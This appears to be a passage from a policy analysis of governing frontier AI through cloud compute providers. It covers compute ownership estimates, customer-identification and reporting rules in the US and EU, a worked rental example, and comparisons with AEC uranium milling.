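A hyperscaler installs chips in servers, connects thousands of them with fast cables so they can work on one problem, and supplies the electricity and cooling. Every hyperscaler except Meta rents out some of its chips. Customers use them over the internet and pay by the hour or under contracts that can last years. Hyperscalers also use many chips themselves, to train their own models and to choose the ads and posts that people see.

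Few AI developers can afford to build their own data centers, so most rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates, in H100-equivalents, how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Computing used | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent company, Google |
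| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Mostly its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Mostly its own data centers |

The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the about 20 million that chip companies had sold by then. The rest probably went to smaller developers and to uses such as choosing ads.

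### Who owns the computing

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI (2026). The next table combines that figure with Epoch AI's estimates for individual owners. The third and fifth rows come from subtraction.

| Owner | Share of AI computing, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | About 25% |
| Meta | About 10% |
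| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | About 36% |
| Chinese companies | Just over 5% |
| Everyone else | About 24% |

The shares are based on the combined speed of the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have sold since 2022. They leave out smuggled chips and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. They include a chip as soon as its maker records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. Most importantly, each chip counts toward the company that owns it, not the one that uses it, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. OpenAI therefore hardly appears in these figures, although it probably used more computing than any other developer.

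Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

### The argument for working through cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that governments use "compute providers", the companies that supply large amounts of computing, as intermediaries. Governments already use banks this way to fight money laundering, and airlines to check passengers. The largest AI models need tens of thousands of chips, so a government working through compute providers could concentrate on the few customers who spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and leave the rest alone.

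Heim and colleagues proposed four jobs for cloud providers: protecting models and data from theft, keeping records of who used how much computing, verifying what customers told the government, and cutting off customers who broke the rules. The government could then check developers' reports against the providers' records.

Cloud providers already hold much of the information they would need. They know who pays, how many chips each customer uses, and basic technical data on how the hardware is running. Heim and colleagues judged that this was probably enough to tell whether a customer was training a large model and how much computing the training took. Providers would need access to a customer's code and data to see which data it trained on or whether it had run a particular safety test.

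The proposal covered companies that supply computing to themselves. Otherwise Google could have avoided the rules by treating DeepMind's work as internal.

### What governments adopted and dropped

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, had already told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a very powerful model. The order set the threshold for reporting at 10^26 calculations until the department chose its own. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

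California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train the most expensive models, and to be able to cut those customers off. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

The AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide chip rule of January 2025, tried to make large cloud companies the main channel for exporting computing. Most countries outside a group of close allies could import only about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027. But a cloud company from the United States or an allied country could apply for special approval to put up to 7% of all its AI computing in any one of those countries. For Google, 7% of 5 million H100-equivalents would have been 350,000, seven times the limit for a whole country. Approved companies had to meet security standards,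 and American ones had to keep at least half their computing in the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The European Union put its duties on developers. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. The act does not ask cloud companies to confirm the developer's count. Heim and colleagues criticized the draft act for lacking practical ways to check, such as random inspections. European law gives cloud companies other policing duties, including finding and reporting images of child sexual abuse, but its privacy rules limit how far they can look into customers' data.

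So for several years, nothing clearly stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as American controls on China tightened, partly because data centers there served Chinese customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to this with its November 2026 export rule. A foreign data center now needs a license to supply Chinese companies with more computing than about 750 H100s provide. According to the National Law Review, the limit also applies to linked data centers that share work and to customers who rent through a middleman. The license requirement also covers computing used to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To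 Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centers already above the limit have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license.

The rule requires a chip seller to ask whether a foreign data center's customers have Chinese owners, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The government tried and failed to impose a customer-identification duty on American cloud companies in 2024. That duty now applies to foreign ones, but only to identify Chinese customers. The rule covers the export and transfer of chips, so it does not seem to reach a data center in the United States that rents computing to a Chinese company.

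### Whether the law allows it

The bureau may have trouble defending the rule in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the bureau's earlier advice that export controls did not apply to renting out computing, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also lobbied for a law giving it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that authority. It now says its October 2023 ban on exporting chips "for an entity" based in China covered rented computing all along.

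The AEC resolved a similar doubt the other way. Its lawyers read the Atomic Energy Act narrowly, and the agency left ventilation out of its contracts.

Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote use of controlled items, issue licenses for it and impose penalties. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not approved it by late November. The policy institute IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

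### A developer rents a cluster

Cedar, an invented European AI developer, wants to rent 10,000 H100s from an American cloud company for 90 days to train a model. At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, this would cost about $65 million.

| Step | What the cloud company sees | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar opens an account | Its name, address and bank, and its owners if the company asks | The account |
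| Cedar reserves the chips | How many, for how long and how closely connected | A cluster of that size |
| Cedar trains the model | Hours used, electricity and traffic between chips | Any further use |
| Cedar copies the model out | A large transfer of data | The transfer, if the company acts in time |
| Cedar's customers use the model | Hours used and traffic from outside | Hosting the model |

The account check can be no more reliable than the ownership records behind it. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* reports, citing CBS News, that a company in Shenzhen owns RiCloud AI, a California firm that buys Nvidia's chips. One of RiCloud's customers was a small whisky importer that moved into AI in 2025 and has since committed to data center deals worth up to $598 million. A cloud company would have approved RiCloud if it checked only for an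 American address, and would have approved the whisky importer if it didn't ask about the importer's business.

The cloud company can measure Cedar's use much more reliably, because it bills for it. An H100 does about 10^15 calculations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and 90 days is 7.8 million seconds. The most that 10,000 chips could do in that time is

10,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million = 7.8 × 10^25 calculations.

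Real training runs reach perhaps 35% of a chip's top speed, which would give 2.7 × 10^25 calculations in 90 days. Cedar would pass the EU's threshold after about 33 days but stay below the one in Biden's order. The cloud company can rule out Cedar passing the second threshold without looking at Cedar's code, because even at top speed the chips could not do 10^26 calculations in 90 days.

The cloud company can also make a good guess at what Cedar is doing. During training, all the chips work at once for weeks and constantly exchange results. Answering users' questions takes smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with the time of day. A developer could try to disguise training as something else, which Heim and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

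The cloud company cannot tell what the model is for, because the electricity use and network traffic would look much the same whether Cedar was training it to design medicines or to break into computers. Similarly, the AEC could not tell from uranium concentrate what conditions were like in the mine.

Most of the cloud company's power over Cedar ends when Cedar copies the model off the company's servers. Cedar can then run it on another company's chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A government that wants to influence training has to set its conditions before or during the run.

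Cedar could also split its work among cloud companies. If it rented 700 H100s, just under the November rule's limit for Chinese customers, and ran them for a year at 35% of top speed, they would do 7.7 × 10^24 calculations, about three-quarters of the EU's threshold. If it rented 700 from each of ten unconnected companies, each would see only a modest customer. Training a single model across ten sites is slow and difficult, so this would be a poor way to build the largest models, but it would work well for running finished ones. To catch it, the cloud companies would have to share their records or send them to one agency.

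### Conditions on customers

The AEC paid the mills, the mills paid the miners, and each payment came with conditions. Miners accepted the conditions to get paid. Cedar, by contrast, pays the cloud company, which can impose conditions only because Cedar needs chips and has trouble finding them elsewhere.

A cloud company's leverage therefore depends on scarcity. Computing was scarce in 2026, when the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If prices collapsed, a customer that one company refused could go to another company that had idle data centers and would be tempted to vet customers less carefully.

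The AEC could also use its contracts to impose other requirements on mills, such as making them buy independent miners' ore at a minimum price. Cloud rules so far only require companies to check customers and turn some away. A government could also require developers to pass certain safety tests before renting a very large cluster. Heim and colleagues made a similar suggestion, that providers refuse to run unlicensed models. That would be closer to a condition in a mill contract, but it would need a licensing system for AI models that the United States does not have.

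A cloud company loses a sale when it refuses a customer, and the government doesn't make up the loss. This gives cloud companies a reason to refuse as few customers as possible, but so far their suppliers have pushed them to refuse more. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies in early November to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. After the export rule came out, companies that sell Nvidia's chips told neoclouds (smaller AI clouds) to take no Chinese customers at all, according to Singh in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, which cites CNBC. The rule still allows rentals below its limit without a license.

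The sellers are understandably cautious, because misjudging a customer risks breaking the export rules. Their caution can make a condition stricter as it passes from one company to the next. The AEC avoided this by stating in the mill contracts exactly what a mill owed a miner.

### The six conditions applied to cloud companies

| Condition | Uranium mills, 1960 | Hyperscalers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
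| Few operators | Partly met: about 20 companies | Partly met: five own 71% of AI computing, and many smaller companies own the rest |
| No way round the stage | Met | Not met: developers can use smaller or foreign clouds, or build their own data centers |
| Measurable output | Met for concentrate | Met for computing used, not for its purpose |
| A dominant buyer | Met in practice | Not met |
| Home jurisdiction | Met | Met for the five hyperscalers, partly met for foreign clouds that depend on American chips |
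| Difficult entry | Met: the AEC offered few new contracts | Partly met: entry is expensive, but new companies are raising the money |

The United States has more direct jurisdiction over hyperscalers than over fabs, because all five hyperscalers are American companies. An American law could require them to identify customers and report large training runs without relying on export controls or on Taiwan.

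To get hyperscalers to check their customers, the government needs legal authority more than purchasing power, so the lack of a dominant buyer matters less than it would if the government wanted them to build something. But the government can't punish a hyperscaler by taking its business away, as the AEC could with a mill. It would have to rely on fines and lawsuits, which the companies can afford to fight.

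The hyperscalers' ties to AI developers are a bigger problem. Google and Meta have their own AI labs, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A rule that made Google report on its customers would also make it report on its own lab, DeepMind, and no outside customer could notice an omission. Milling companies with their own mines had a similar conflict of interest, but they had to deliver their concentrate to Grand Junction, where the AEC weighed it, whereas nobody outside Google measures its computing.

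A cloud company with its own AI lab might also favor that lab when chips run short, much as milling companies preferred their own ore. The AEC countered this by requiring mills to buy ore from independent mines, but no American law requires a cloud company to rent chips to a competitor.

Even without such a law, the largest developers have several suppliers. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Tennessee with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. The owner was xAI, a competing developer that is now part of SpaceX. If one supplier cut off OpenAI or Anthropic, the developer would lose a lot of computing at once, and the other suppliers would have little to spare, but it could keep working.

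SpaceX's data centers also show that a developer that can raise enough money doesn't need a hyperscaler. A government would have to regulate such a company directly. That may not matter much, because only about five developers train the largest models, and a government that knows who they are can approach them without a cloud company's help. Cloud companies' records would still help it check what the developers report and find customers it had never heard of.

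Foreign governments own or support some cloud companies, which may refuse to show their records to American officials or auditors. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds AI data centers, and the Chinese state controls China Telecom. The United States can threaten to withhold chips from Humain, but it lacks that leverage over China Telecom, where restricted Nvidia B300 chips have already turned up, according to Tom's Hardware.

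### Whether the spending is adding operators

The AEC's buying raised the number of private milling companies from two in 1950 to about 20 in 1960. The next table shows what eight companies expect to spend on buildings and equipment. The first four figures come from Fitzgerald, and the others come from *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an article on a German investors' site.

| Company | Planned spending for 2026 (billions) |
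|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 |
| Google | $195–205 |
| Microsoft | $170 |
| Meta | $135–145 |
| Oracle (year to May 2027) | $92.5 |
| SpaceX | $85.6 |
| CoreWeave | $38 |
| Nebius | $27 |

SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius account for about $151 billion of the $973 billion total, or 15%. The figures include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. SpaceX may soon matter much more. The Financial Times reported that it plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centers in 2027, according to Finance.ua's Russian-language summary, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. That would be more than Amazon is spending on everything in 2026.

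The spending is adding operators, but through the end of 2025 the largest owners were growing faster than the rest. The five hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points in less than two years. Uranium milling opened up to new companies because the AEC offered them what it offered established companies, a buyer for years ahead. Unlike new cloud companies, hyperscalers can pay for much of their expansion with profits from other businesses.

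New cloud companies ("neoclouds") do get long contracts, but from other companies. Meta rents computing from CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents it from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. In these deals Microsoft and Meta have roughly the same role the AEC had, as large customers whose contracts persuade others to build.

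These buyers could pull back more suddenly than the AEC did. The five hyperscalers spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). In a Bank of America survey that November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a spending cut within six months. A cut would probably hurt the neoclouds most, and if they failed or were bought, the hyperscalers' share would rise again.

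OpenAI and Anthropic may become more important customers than either Microsoft or Meta. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. In what it calls a naive illustration, their share starts at 20% and reaches about 80% within five years because their computing grows a third faster than the world's. Cloud companies would then depend on two buyers, much as the mills depended on one, and would find it very hard to refuse either.
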